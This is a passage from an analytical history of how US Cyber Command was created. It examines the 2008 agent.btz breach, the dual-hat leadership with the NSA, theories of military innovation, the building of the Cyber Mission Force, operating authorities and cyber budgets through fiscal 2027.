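Their doubts began with the worm. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old program that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007. It could search a computer for data and let an outsider control the machine, but the classified networks had so few internet connections that its creator might never have learned it was there. Shachtman asked why a spy agency would launch such a weak attack. One officer told him that Russian hackers had used the code before, then added, "But who knows?"

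SecurityWeek reported that computer security specialists also found Lynn's story hard to believe. It said he had accused a foreign intelligence agency of inserting the drive, which would have required an agent on or near a US base. But Lynn had written only that the agency put the code on the drive, so a soldier could have picked up the infection by accident.

Nakashima's sources thought the infection was probably an accident. The largest number of infections was in Afghanistan, where someone may have used a drive in an infected computer at an internet café before plugging it into a classified machine. The worm had been circulating for months, and a Finnish security company had found it on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. Some former officials saw evidence that Russians had helped develop it but suspected organized criminals, or thought others might have adapted it later.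 Others were certain its creators had aimed it at the Defense Department. Russia called the accusation groundless.

These accounts are less contradictory than they seem. An intelligence agency could have released a simple worm and waited to see where people carried it, so the worm could have reached a particular laptop by luck. When Shachtman pressed him, Lynn said the intrusion "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not discuss the evidence. The public record is therefore not enough to determine who was responsible.

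Officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence that the worm ever reached a master computer or delivered secret documents to anyone. Lynn's article is consistent with this, since it described the program as "poised to deliver operational plans." Lynn conceded to Shachtman that agent.btz was not the most capable threat, but he thought this strengthened the case for a new strategy, because even a weak program had compromised classified systems.

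Lynn was right that the department had struggled with a minor worm, whoever made it. But he was also writing to promote the new strategy, and he told Shachtman he had discussed the incident to highlight the policy responses.

### From a memo to a working command

At the time, JTF-GNO handled defense and the Joint Functional Component Command-Network Warfare handled attack, both under Strategic Command. The military's offensive operators had offered ways to neutralize agent.btz on computers outside the military, including some abroad. Senior officials refused because they considered the worm espionage, not an attack that would justify such an aggressive response.

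In a Defense Department memo of 23 June 2009, Gates told Strategic Command to dissolve both organizations and replace them with Cyber Command. The NSA's director would gain a fourth star and lead the new command. DISA's director would give up his command but keep providing technical help. The order reversed the separation of 2004.

The Pentagon did not present the new command as a dramatic step. Associated Press' *Gates approves creation of new cyber command* (2009) described a "low-key launch." Fort Meade was only the "preferred" location, and *Gates Establishes New Cyber Subcommand* (Miles, 2009) reported that the choice depended on an environmental review.

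The new command's policy was less settled than its structure. Nextgov's *Cyber Command creation leaves key details to be addressed* (2009) reported that Michèle Flournoy, the under secretary of defense for policy, would lead a review of the command's policy and strategy. Gates had asked for a plan by 1 September 2009 defining the command's missions and its relations with the services and other agencies. The final plan was dated 25 January 2010, almost five months late.

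Alexander also needed the Senate's approval for his new post and fourth star. At his confirmation hearing in April 2010, Senator Carl Levin, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, asked what the command could do in several hypothetical cases. In one, a foreign attacker struck the US power grid through computers inside the United States. Alexander replied that DHS would have the lead. Senators also worried that the military's technical abilities had outpaced law and policy. They confirmed him in May, and Cyber Command began operating on 21 May.

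The merger happened in stages. On its first day, Cyber Command took over the attack organization's missions and began combining them with JTF-GNO's, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *USCYBERCOM Announcement Message* (2010). JTF-GNO kept its own structure for the time being, but its deputy commander also became Cyber Command's head of current operations, so the same officer ran the day-to-day work in both. Staff from the two organizations formed a joint operations center that worked around the clock. The new headquarters relied on Strategic Command for administrative work it could not handle itself.

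Nakashima writes that the command became fully operational on 31 October 2010, although Chilton had advised Gates to wait. In his U.S. Strategic Command memo, Chilton called approval of an operation named Gladiator Phoenix "the necessary first step" toward giving Alexander the authorities he needed.

In the summer of 2009, Pentagon officials began an effort called Gladiator Phoenix to set rules for defending networks. An early draft would have let the military act against an imminent attack that threatened deaths, serious injuries or damage to national or economic security, even if the target was a privately owned system in the United States. The military would have had to coordinate with the agencies affected and use the least force that could stop the attack.

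Almost every other agency involved objected. The Justice Department did not want a legal precedent for military action on domestic networks. The CIA resisted military activity abroad, which it considered its territory, and the State Department feared that the military might disrupt a computer in a friendly country without asking. DHS wanted to remain the lead agency at home. General James Cartwright, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also thought Cyber Command and Strategic Command were asking for "way too much authority."

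In February 2011, about three months after declaring Cyber Command fully operational, the Defense Department received an order that confined the military to defending its own networks unless the president gave special permission.

### One officer, two jobs

The dual-hat arrangement, which put Alexander in charge of both organizations, partly extended existing practice. The NSA's director had already run the attack organization for about four years, and Gates expanded the job to include defending every network in the department.

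The worm showed why defenders might want to work for the NSA's director. The NSA had found it, written the fix and spied abroad for new versions, while the task force had relied on others for this work. Lynn wrote that linking network defense to signals intelligence was one of the most important reasons for creating Cyber Command.

The link made possible what Lynn called "active defense." Sensors at the boundary between military networks and the internet would detect and stop malicious code automatically, and teams would hunt for intruders who got through. The sensors would not have kept agent.btz out, because someone carried it in on a drive. Hunting for intruders was more relevant, since that was how the NSA had found the worm. Ordinary precautions, such as turning off autorun, would also have helped.

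Cost was another reason. MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* says Cyber Command could use the NSA's people, buildings and technology while it built its own, and that the shared leadership was supposed to be temporary. A single leader could also decide quickly whether to use access to an enemy's network for an attack or preserve it for intelligence.

That last advantage is also a weakness. Two officials who disagreed about whether to give up a source of intelligence would have to take the dispute to someone above them, but an officer who holds both jobs can settle it himself, and his superiors may never learn that there was a conflict. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in 2025 that some people in the intelligence agencies also thought Cyber Command was hoarding the NSA's resources. Others were uncomfortable with a military officer running the country's largest spy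 agency. Splitting the jobs would not necessarily resolve that second objection, because the NSA had military directors long before Cyber Command existed.

Under Gates's memo, if the NSA director's post became vacant, Cyber Command's deputy would take over the command and the NSA's deputy would run the agency until another general or admiral filled the job. But after President Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, in April 2025, Lieutenant General William Hartman led both organizations in an acting capacity for almost a year, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*.

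One officer still leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual-hat. Trump tried to end it in the last days of his first term, but military leaders resisted. His advisers revived the idea before his second term, then informally dropped it in 2025 after senior national security officials concluded that a split would take too much time and money. Congress had already prohibited a split until Cyber Command had the systems and tools to operate alone, and The Record reported in December 2025 that the year's defense bill added more protection for the arrangement.

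The Senate confirmed Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA*, Rudd, who had no direct experience in cyberspace, had praised the shared leadership in written testimony. He also told senators he would keep reviewing how well it worked. In September, *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital*, a Romanian newspaper article by a retired general (Grumaz, 2026), described Rudd as still leading both organizations and planning to restore Tailored Access Operations, whose name the NSA had retired in 2016.

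### Five events compared

Eligible Receiver, Solar Sunrise, Moonlight Maze and Titan Rain had all shown that outsiders could get into military computers. Titan Rain was the US government's name for a series of intrusions between about 2003 and 2005. Investigators traced them to China, but nobody publicly proved that the Chinese government was behind them. The intruders copied sensitive but unclassified files from military sites, defense contractors and national laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories fired Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst who, according to press accounts from 2005, had traced some of the intruders through other people's computers on his own time and given his findings to the Army and the FBI.

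| Event | Systems breached | Who found it | Effect on fighting forces | Ready owner and plan? | Senior sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Headquarters of several major commands | Nobody had to; the Joint Staff organized it | Interrupted email and telephone service in an exercise | Neither | Kenneth Minihan, NSA director | Officials began looking for an owner |
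| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Unclassified servers at military bases | Air Force monitors | No serious damage, but alarm during preparations for Iraq | Plans under discussion, no owner | John Hamre, deputy secretary of defense | JTF-CND, for defense |
| Moonlight Maze, noticed 1998 | Unclassified systems at Defense, NASA, Energy and universities | Network administrators | Theft of files, no known disruption | JTF-CND in formation, with few powers over spying | Hamre, already backing JTF-CND | Investigation, no new command |
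| Titan Rain, about 2003–05 | Unclassified systems at military sites, contractors and laboratories | Government and laboratory analysts | Theft of files, no known disruption | Owners for defense and attack, no plan to merge them | None apparent in public accounts | Investigation, no new command |
| Buckshot Yankee, 2008 | Classified and unclassified networks, including Central Command's | NSA | Ban on thumb drives during two wars, no confirmed theft | Two organizations, with a merger under consideration | Robert Gates, secretary of defense | Cyber Command |

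Operation Buckshot Yankee looks like the obvious trigger in the table partly because it came last. Two of the four earlier events, Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, together led to the first joint task force. The other two, which produced no new organization, were both long spying campaigns against unclassified systems.

### Was it severe enough to force the change?

Lynn and other officials described Buckshot Yankee as a turning point because it was so serious. If they meant the harm done, a comparison with earlier intrusions doesn't support them. The intruders in Moonlight Maze and Titan Rain took large amounts of material, while US investigators found no proof that agent.btz took anything.

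The breach was also severe because the worm reached classified networks that carried the battle plans while the United States was fighting two wars. Before 2008, the Pentagon "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," Lynn told an audience, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Live*. The military had tolerated years of theft from unclassified systems partly because it believed its most important secrets were on the classified ones.

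The ban on thumb drives then disrupted the work of officers in the field, which earlier intrusions such as Moonlight Maze had not done. An officer in Afghanistan who had never thought about network security now had to find another way to move his imagery. Chilton said that a year earlier "cyberspace was not commanders' business," and that commanders had left it to system administrators. He had an interest in saying so, because his headquarters was responsible for cyberspace and gained a large new subordinate command, but the backlash that Nakashima describes supports his account.

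The severity of the breach therefore explains why it got so much attention better than it explains why the military created a command in response. The most direct lessons of agent.btz were to control removable drives, turn off autorun and find out how many computers the department owned. The military did much of this without a new command. It sped up the installation of a system for detecting threats on individual computers and made security training and software updates mandatory. None of these measures required putting defenders and attackers under one officer.

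### Somewhere to put the job

In 1997 the Joint Staff had nobody to give the problem to, and creating JTF-CND took eighteen months. By 2008 most of the organizational work was done. The attack and defense organizations each had a three-star commander and reported to Strategic Command.

Gates also had an existing legal basis for his memo in the Unified Command Plan, in which the president assigns missions to combatant commands. The version dated 17 December 2008 already gave Strategic Command the cyberspace missions, so Gates could tell it to pass them to a subordinate command. This is why he could write that he was not expanding Strategic Command's authorities, and probably why the services had less to fight about than in 1998.

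Titan Rain is the difficult case for this explanation. The Pentagon had a joint task force for network operations throughout those years, but instead of building a stronger one, it separated defense from attack while the intrusions were going on. An existing organization made a merger easier but did not require one. JTF-GNO could even have contributed to the delay, because officials who asked who was in charge of a spying case already had an answer.

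### A merger already under discussion

Cartwright had complained in February 2007 that attackers and defenders were not sharing information. Shachtman reports that senior officers were considering consolidation before November 2008, and that Buckshot Yankee "turbo-charged that process." The Air Force had also stopped work on its own major command in August 2008, two months before the discovery, which removed the most ambitious rival to a joint solution.

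Warner goes further, writing that "modest operational successes" by the two organizations helped convince Gates in 2008 that he could and should link them under one commander. On this account, Gates was building on success, whereas Lynn describes a response to failure. Warner does not name the successes or say whether Gates made up his mind before or after October. The cleanup of agent.btz was JTF-GNO's largest job that year, and the NSA's overnight fix was probably the most impressive piece of defensive work. Gates could therefore have been encouraged by the response to the same intrusion that alarmed Lynn.

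Nakashima's account is closer to Shachtman's. She writes that the breach strengthened the argument for a cyber command and gave Alexander a platform to press a case others were already making, that the command should be able to use the NSA's intelligence to defend military systems. Alexander called the breach "a great catalyst." His judgment deserves somewhat less weight because he benefited from the outcome, but calling the breach a catalyst implies that it sped up a change that could have happened without it, which is a more modest claim than Lynn's.

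The worm very likely brought the decision forward, though nobody can say by how many months or years. Officials had complained about the split for at least twenty months before the worm without ending it, and Gates ended it on paper eight months after. It is much less likely that the military would otherwise have kept the two organizations apart indefinitely, because they shared a superior who had called the arrangement dysfunctional, and no single service was going to get the job.

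The shock probably had more influence on who would run the new command. An officer with no intelligence job could have led the merged headquarters, or it could have stayed close to DISA, which hosted the defenders and could repair the networks. After October 2008 the NSA had the strongest claim to lead it, because its analysts had found a worm that the responsible task force had missed.

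## Who pushed the change through, and what gave them leverage?

By the end of 2008 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had the best claim to run a merged cyber command, but he could not create one himself. Since the mid-1990s, other officers had also seen the danger and had ideas about how to respond, but most worked in offices that could only advise. How far each officer got depended heavily on what his job allowed him to do.

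### Three theories of military change

*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) describes a 2006 survey in which Adam Grissom sorted research on how armed forces change into four schools. One concerns culture and another concerns rivalry between services. The other two, which began with the political scientists Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen, look at who holds power over a military organization.

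Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that civilian leaders who fear an enemy have to force change on their armed forces, with help from "mavericks," officers with unconventional ideas willing to work with outsiders. If he is right, the services should have resisted the change until a civilian overruled them on the advice of a few dissenting officers.

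Rosen thought that change comes from inside a service. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), he held that senior officers have to redefine how their service will fight and give young officers who follow the new approach a path to promotion. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) recounts his example of Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the US Navy's aviation bureau. Aviators objected to Moffett because he came from battleships, but he could win power struggles within the officer corps that they would probably have lost. Rosen counted 24 years from the Navy's first serious look at aviation in 1919 to its finished carrier doctrine in 1943. If his theory fits the cyber case, respected senior officers should have opened careers in the field, and the new organizations should have grown as officers in those careers rose.

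John Kingdon studied how issues reach the US government's agenda, not how militaries change. In his account, problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately, and a brief opening occasionally lets people he called policy entrepreneurs join them. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Policy & Politics, 2018) explains that by the time officials notice a problem, it is too late to start working out a solution, so entrepreneurs prepare one and then look for a problem it could solve. On this theory, a network intrusion should lead to a new organization only if someone already has a plan and a way to promote it.

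### What each advocate could use

| Advocate | Position | What he could do | What he could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Cebrowski and William Gravell | Joint Staff, from 1994 | Set up an office and choose the language it used | Compel companies or the services |
| Kenneth Minihan | NSA director, from 1996 | Have a red team break into military headquarters | Command the networks it broke into |
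| John Campbell | JTF-CND commander, 1998–2000 | Speak to combat officers as one of them | Give many orders without the services' consent |
| Michael Wynne | Secretary of the Air Force, 2005–08 | Reorganize his own service | Bind the Army or Navy |
| James Cartwright | Head of Strategic Command, 2004–07 | Rearrange his own staff and complain to Congress | End the split between attack and defense |
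| Keith Alexander | NSA director and head of the attack organization | Offer people, buildings and intelligence | Create a command |
| Robert Gates | Secretary of defense, from 2006 | Create the command and choose its leader | Give it power over civilian networks |

At the NSA, Minihan had a red team that could demonstrate the intrusions he could only describe in his two previous jobs. Its work gave him proof and the attention of senior commanders, but not the power to decide who should fix the problem.

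Gravell could not give orders to companies either, so he chose a name for the work that suited their lawyers, though the name probably lowered the work's standing with combat officers.

Campbell never asked to lead the task force. The office that managed Air Force generals had told him he would spend 18 months in the Pentagon and then return to flying. David Bryan, who later succeeded him, was in the room when Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre asked who was in charge. Bryan told the Atlantic Council panel that he doubted Campbell had volunteered and thought somebody had kicked Campbell's chair.

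Campbell's standing as a fighter pilot helped get the task force started, but the services still limited its powers. He said planners wanted it to have operational control of the services' network defense units. The services would accept only tactical control, which gave the task force much less power to direct those units. Campbell said the arrangement depended on "the consent of the governed."

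In 2000, Bryan asked to meet his subordinate commanders and found that he had none, so he invited the officers who ran network defense in each service instead. The Army sent three people and the Air Force two, and Bryan had to talk the Navy into sending anyone. The officers agreed to cooperate when he issued directives, an understanding he called "the great get-along."

Support from individual senior officers mattered for the same reason. Admiral Dennis Blair had backed the task force as director of the Joint Staff. He later became head of Pacific Command, where Bryan was running communications, and put money and talented people into Bryan's network center.

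Cartwright had more formal power than any of them except Gates, since the attack and defense organizations both reported to him. But their commanders also ran the NSA and DISA, which did not report to him, so he probably needed the secretary of defense to merge the attack and defense organizations. He was also an unreliable ally, because he later thought Cyber Command was asking for too much authority.

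### Alexander's campaign

Minihan and Alexander both led the NSA, about ten years apart. In 1997 the services refused to let the agency direct their network defenses, despite its technical skill. But after the Pentagon separated attack from defense in 2004, the NSA's director also led the military's attack organization. Alexander could therefore ask for the defensive mission as a joint commander as well as the head of an intelligence agency.

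He mainly argued that a cyber command should be able to use the NSA's intelligence, and he could cite the worm agent.btz as an example. Anyone who wanted the command somewhere else also had to explain why the military should pay to duplicate the NSA's skills.

Warner writes that Alexander "advocated for the Command's creation." After Gates agreed, Alexander had to get the services to supply its forces. In 2010 he asked the Army for its cyber forces. Andrew Hall, a retired colonel who later directed the Army Cyber Institute, recalled that the Army had no such forces and "didn't know what General Alexander meant." Each service trained and organized its specialists differently. In 2012 Alexander told Congress that the department needed a single standard, and he later promised other commanders teams with known abilities that they could plan around like any other unit.

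General Keith Alexander got Cyber Command's headquarters working quickly by putting operations first. His successor, Admiral Michael Rogers, told Congress in 2015 that the command's builders had cut its staffing "to the bone" and given up support functions it needed.

### Officers who pushed from below

All the advocates in the table held senior posts or worked for someone who did. Griffin notes that research on military change long focused on people like them and neglected changes that started lower down. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, which Erica Lonergan and Jack Snyder of Columbia University published in the Texas National Security Review in 2025, examines one such change, the creation of the Army's cyber branch in 2014.

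An Army branch, such as infantry or armor, trains officers from the start of their careers and gives them a professional identity. The Army usually fits new technology into the branches it has. In 1950, for example, it turned the cavalry into the armor branch. It did not create an aviation branch until almost four decades after the Air Force became independent in 1947. The Army created its cyber branch just ten years after the Joint Chiefs called cyberspace a domain, and no other service created anything like it.

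Lonergan and Snyder interviewed officers and Army civilians, mostly in 2022, and read what the reformers had written at the time. They concluded that a small group of "culture entrepreneurs" had driven the change. These officers worked at the edges of the Signal Corps, military intelligence and related fields, and many taught or did research at the US Military Academy at West Point. Some were arguing for a cyber branch as early as 2009.

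The reformers presented cyber operations as combat. They called the Army's new branch "Cyber" because they thought "Cyber Corps" sounded like a support organization. Its insignia has crossed lightning bolts, modeled on the infantry's crossed rifles and the artillery's crossed cannons. "No one asked us for the insignia; we just did it," one of its designers said. The Army accepted the reformers' view and classified Cyber with its combat branches.

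The reformers had much less success changing how the Army managed careers. They wanted gifted specialists to be able to spend decades on technical work without taking command, and they wanted the Army to fill some technical jobs by skill rather than rank. Jen Buckner, the first commandant of the Army's cyber school, asked of someone with a doctorate in quantum science, "are you going to tell them to go lead a platoon?" But the Army kept its central promotion boards and its preference for generalists, so technically strong officers still had to move into command posts to advance. Gregory Conti, one of the leading reformers, told researchers that cyber was "always an afterthought" in Army culture.

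Lonergan and Snyder used this single case to develop a theory rather than test one. They also relied heavily on the people who had built the branch, who saw themselves as mavericks and had reason to emphasize their own role.

The reformers also had powerful sponsors. Lonergan and Snyder name Alexander and General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, as the senior officers who did most to bring about the decision. The order establishing the branch gave few details, which left room for the reformers' ideas. In the Navy, an official study group proposed a similar community of cyber warfare officers in 2008, but two successive chiefs of naval operations turned it down. Pressure from below shaped the Army's branch, but the Navy's experience suggests that it would not have been enough without a willing chief of staff.

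### How the theories fit the record

Posen's theory fits the moments of decision. Hamre, a civilian, insisted on an answer in 1998, and Gates ordered the merger in 2009. The Navy created a separate career field for cyber personnel only after Congress intervened, nearly ten years after the Army created its branch. But a civilian secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, also separated attack from defense in 2004. Wynne was a civilian too, and his plan ended with his dismissal. Gates also did not have to overrule a united military, because Cartwright and Alexander already wanted attack and defense together. Civilian power therefore explains why Gates's order took effect better than why he gave it.

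Rosen's theory does not fit the 2009 decision well because the new organizations were joint, while each service controls its own promotions. Moffett could use his bureau to build careers in naval aviation, but Campbell led his task force for about 18 months and had no say over who became an admiral. Most of the lasting career reforms also came after the Gates memo, including the Air Force's conversion of its communications officers and the Army's cyber branch. The Army had abolished an earlier attempt in 2006. So promotion paths cannot have produced Cyber Command, although they may help explain whether the services could staff it.

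Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) summarizes another of Rosen's claims, that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime because war leaves too little time and too much risk. Gates created Cyber Command during two wars, but neither was a fight over networks, and the headquarters that changed were in the United States. The case is therefore only weak evidence against Rosen's claim.

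Kingdon's theory fits best, because Eligible Receiver exposed the problem before anyone had a plan, whereas Buckshot Yankee came when officials already had a merger in mind. Campbell's recollections suggest the idea of a merger was much older. He said he had expected the task force to last "two or three years tops" before becoming part of something like a sub-unified command, the kind Gates created a decade later. Campbell was speaking in 2012, though, when he already knew the outcome.

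The theory is also the easiest of the three to fit to events afterward, because the clearest sign of an opening is that a proposal succeeded. It is less useful for explaining why some well-prepared advocates fail. Rod Beckstrom, who ran the civilian cyber center, reported directly to a cabinet secretary and still resigned after about a year. The advocates who succeeded offered something other people needed or had the support of someone who could give orders.

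### Foresight or ambition?

Participants in these events supplied much of the evidence about them. Pentagon insiders who wanted more emphasis on cyber operations began presenting the history as a series of wake-up calls in the 1990s. The Atlantic Council panel was part of a project to produce the first book on the history of cyber conflict. The panel's moderator, Healey, had helped negotiate the task force's charter for the Air Force. When Campbell praised the decision to add law enforcement specialists to the staff, Healey said, "that was me." He invited the audience, which included many of the task force's veterans, to correct a draft of the history.

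Such people know things that no document records, but they are often vague about dates. Campbell thought the charter was finished in the summer of 1998, and someone in the audience corrected the date to 2 November. A more serious problem is that none of the three panelists had resisted the task force, and the fullest record of the Navy's objections is a paper that Healey wrote for the Air Force.

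Ambition could explain many of the same actions as foresight. *A Political History of the United States Space Force* (Garretson, 2025) treats bureaucratic politics and policy entrepreneurs as separate explanations for that service's creation. They are hard to separate in the cyber case because the most effective advocate, Alexander, wanted a command that he would then lead. He gained a fourth star, as did the next two officers to hold the job.

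The campaign to make Cyber Command a full combatant command looks like a pursuit of status. In CNAS's *Getting to Ground Truth on the Elevation of U.S. Cyber Command* (2017), a former Pentagon cyber policy official wrote that the change would not let the command do anything it couldn't already do. The official saw no reason to oppose the change but thought its supporters had oversold it.

Some of the evidence suggests that self-importance was not the main motive. Bryan, who led the task force when it had both the attack and defense missions, recalled concluding by about 2003 that attack was 30 percent of his mission but took 70 percent of his time. He thought a failed attack might embarrass the country, whereas a failed defense would put it at risk. An officer who cared mainly about his own importance would have had little reason to play down attack, the more glamorous part of the job.

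Ambition also does not explain the timing, because the NSA and the services had wanted larger roles for years before Gates acted. It better explains why nobody with Alexander's influence campaigned as hard for better maintenance as for a new command. Air Force investigators had found that most of the serious break-ins they examined from 1998 involved known flaws or ignored rules, so anyone motivated only by the danger should have given maintenance at least equal priority.

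## What did domain status change in budgets, commands and forces?

The Joint Chiefs called cyberspace a domain in 2004, and Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009. The five-year gap makes it possible to separate, at least roughly, the effects of the domain label from those of the command.

Calling cyberspace a domain changed little by itself. In the year the Joint Chiefs adopted the term, the Pentagon separated network attack from network defense. Strategic Command issued a concept for running and protecting networks in 2005, and the Joint Chiefs wrote their classified cyberspace strategy in 2006. Only the Air Force tried to build a large organization for the new domain, and it ended up with a numbered air force. After Gordon England's 2008 memo, no service could use the term to claim the mission or its funding.

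By the end of 2010, within months of Cyber Command's creation, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force each had a headquarters to support it. Strategic Command had also given Cyber Command operational control of various service cyber units, Warner writes. The services had refused to give JTF-CND that power in 1998.

A command can also exist without its own domain. Transportation Command moves troops and supplies by land, sea and air, and Special Operations Command uses forces from several services. Autonomous systems such as drones are not a domain and operate in several, but in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would let the Pentagon create a combatant command for them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

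The word "domain" had a slower effect. It lets officials compare cyberspace with land, sea, air and space and ask why it lacks something the others have. Keith Alexander made that comparison in 2013, when he promised other commanders cyber units they could use like forces in "any other military domain." Supporters of a separate cyber service make the same comparison today.

### Building the teams

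Cyber Command began short of headquarters staff and had trouble working out what forces it could call on. The command and its service headquarters together had roughly 11,000 people, but the services trained them differently, so it was hard to tell how much force the department could direct at a particular problem.

The Cyber Mission Force, which Ashton Carter approved in late 2012, was the answer to that problem. The Pentagon planned its 133 standardized teams in three main groups:

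- 13 National Mission Teams, with 8 support teams, to defend the country against major attacks on critical infrastructure;
- 27 Combat Mission Teams, with 17 support teams, to help other combatant commanders with their operations;
- 68 Cyber Protection Teams, to defend the military's own networks.

Slightly more than half of the teams were therefore defensive. One supporter, Representative Jim Langevin, worried about the staffing required, calling it "enormous" and noting how much training the teams would need.

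The command also added headquarters to direct the teams. The Cyber National Mission Force, created in early 2014, took charge of the National Mission Teams. A year later the command set up another headquarters, under the director of DISA, to oversee the daily running and defense of the department's networks. DISA had lost its command role when Gates merged the attack and defense organizations. It regained one within five years, presumably because the department still needed the people who ran its networks.

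By 2020 Cyber Command had 1,778 military and civilian staff, not counting contractors. Warner, the command's historian, thinks that if it had never existed, the government would probably have improvised ways to attack and defend networks, though more slowly and with more risk. That is plausible, because the Pentagon improvised this way between 1998 and 2009. But it is hard to see who, without the command, would have made four services build teams to one standard.

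### Were the teams ready?

In 2018 Cyber Command certified that all 133 teams had enough trained and equipped people to carry out their missions. *United States Cyber Force* (2024), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws on more than 75 interviews with current and retired officers who had led cyber units. Several of them described the certifications as hollow, saying the command moved a limited number of capable people from team to team so that each team looked complete when its turn came to be certified.

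The claim that the same people counted toward more than one team rests on interviews by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) with officers it did not name. Outsiders therefore cannot check the officers' accounts or tell how many teams they had seen. FDD also wanted Congress to create a separate cyber service, and reports of a broken system strengthened its case.

Other evidence suggests, however, that the force was short of people. According to Warner, the Cyber Mission Force had 5,094 active-duty service members and civilians at the start of 2020, about 82 percent of the 6,187 posts Carter had approved. The command does not appear to have counted reservists, which may explain some of the gap. In 2016 Congress had ordered a two-year effort to generate forces because the teams had not reached a sustainable level of readiness. In 2022 congressional auditors reported that every service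 still had trouble keeping qualified cyber personnel.

The Pentagon announced in 2022 that it would add 14 teams by 2026, bringing the total to 147. By the middle of 2023 it was clear that the Navy could not deliver its four of the new teams for at least a few years, because it had to improve the readiness of the people it already had. The Navy's difficulties make it unlikely that the force the command certified in 2018 was stable, though the certification could still have been honest, since a team can be complete when certified and decline later.

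FDD blamed the services because each recruited, trained and promoted cyber specialists under its own rules, and none made cyberspace its priority. In 2022 auditors found that the Army was not offering enlistment bonuses to cyber personnel. FDD also complained that officers without technical experience were commanding cyber units, which it compared to putting an infantry unit under someone who had never fired a rifle.

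The number of posts may be a poor measure of strength. An Air Force lieutenant colonel told FDD that 10 percent of the cyber workforce provided 90 percent of the value. If that impression is even roughly right, losing a few experts could weaken a team much more than its staffing figures would show.

General Joshua Rudd, the current commander of Cyber Command, told the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that the command had run about 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Operators Are Deployed in Place*, by a former Cyber Command lawyer, describes people who track foreign adversaries all day, go home to their families and may be called back a few hours later. A study that Congress ordered found that the support available to them is inadequate, which puts the cyber force's long-term readiness at risk.

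### Permission to operate

Cyber Command also needed permission to use its teams. The February 2011 order had largely confined the military to its own networks. In late 2012 President Obama approved Presidential Policy Directive 20, a classified set of rules for cyber operations outside US networks. According to the public summary, the government would take "the least action necessary to mitigate threats" and prefer defense and law enforcement over attack.

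The campaign against the Islamic State tested these arrangements. In 2016 Cyber Command could support US forces in Iraq and Syria, but the group kept some of its media servers in other countries. Attacking those servers required agreement among several agencies and approval from the White House. Internal documents from Glowing Symphony, the operation against the group's media network, contain complaints that settling the agencies' objections delayed some missions.

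The documents come from Cyber Command, which had an interest in fewer reviews. The reviewers also had reason to be careful, because the servers were in countries with which the United States was not at war. Carter, by then secretary of defense, blamed both sides. He wrote that the command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" against the group, and that when it did have something useful, intelligence agencies tried to delay or prevent its use. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command, was more positive and credited cyber operations with helping to protect troops on the ground. Carter left office in January 2017, before much of the work Votel praised.

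The rules for military cyber operations changed in 2018. In August Congress affirmed that secret military operations in cyberspace could count as "traditional military activity," which exempted them from the rules on covert action and largely settled a question lawyers had argued over since before Cyber Command existed. It also allowed the president to order the command to disrupt attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if that country was waging a sustained campaign against the United States. President Trump replaced the procedures in Obama's directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which made it easier to approve military cyber operations. The Biden administration reportedly changed parts of the memorandum but kept most of it.

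Cyber Command had already proposed a more active approach, which it called "persistent engagement." Its teams would work continuously in foreign networks to expose or disrupt hostile hackers, rather than wait for an attack. In the fall of 2018 it carried out offensive operations to protect the midterm elections from Russian interference. It also began sending teams, at other governments' invitation, to look for intruders on their networks.

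The command regarded the quiet election as a success. Warner notes that this is hard to judge without Russian records, because nobody outside Russia knows what its hackers would otherwise have done. The operations do show that the command was acting more often and farther from its own networks than it had under the 2011 order.

Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May of the same year. In the defense law for fiscal 2017, Congress had directed the executive branch to create such a command, and Obama had supported both elevating it and ending the dual-hat. Trump's defense secretary, James Mattis, elevated the command but left the dual-hat in place.

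So much changed in 2018 that it is hard to say which change had the most effect. Elevation gave the commander a direct line to the secretary of defense and a stronger position when asking for money. But the memorandum and the new law probably mattered more, because the rules for approving operations determined what the teams could do. Both came more than a decade after the Joint Chiefs adopted the word "domain," and both were responses to adversaries' behavior.

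### Who controls the money

For most of its history, Cyber Command depended on the services to buy its equipment, though it could sign contracts of its own worth up to $75 million a year. In the defense law for fiscal 2022, Congress gave it "enhanced budgetary control," which means the command directly manages the money for equipping the Cyber Mission Force. The change was due to take full effect in 2024.

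The command's budget grew accordingly, from $596 million in fiscal 2020 to a request of about $2.9 billion for fiscal 2024. Much of the increase was probably money the services would otherwise have managed, so it reflects a transfer of control as much as new spending. According to FDD, the services themselves requested $13.5 billion for cyberspace in 2024, and the command still relied on them to spend much of the money Congress gave it.

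The administration requested $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, according to the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, as the government has called the Defense Department since 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* put the previous year's request at about $15.1 billion, so the increase was more than a third. The total defense request rose faster, by 44 percent to $1.45 trillion, so cyberspace's share fell slightly, to about 1.4 percent.

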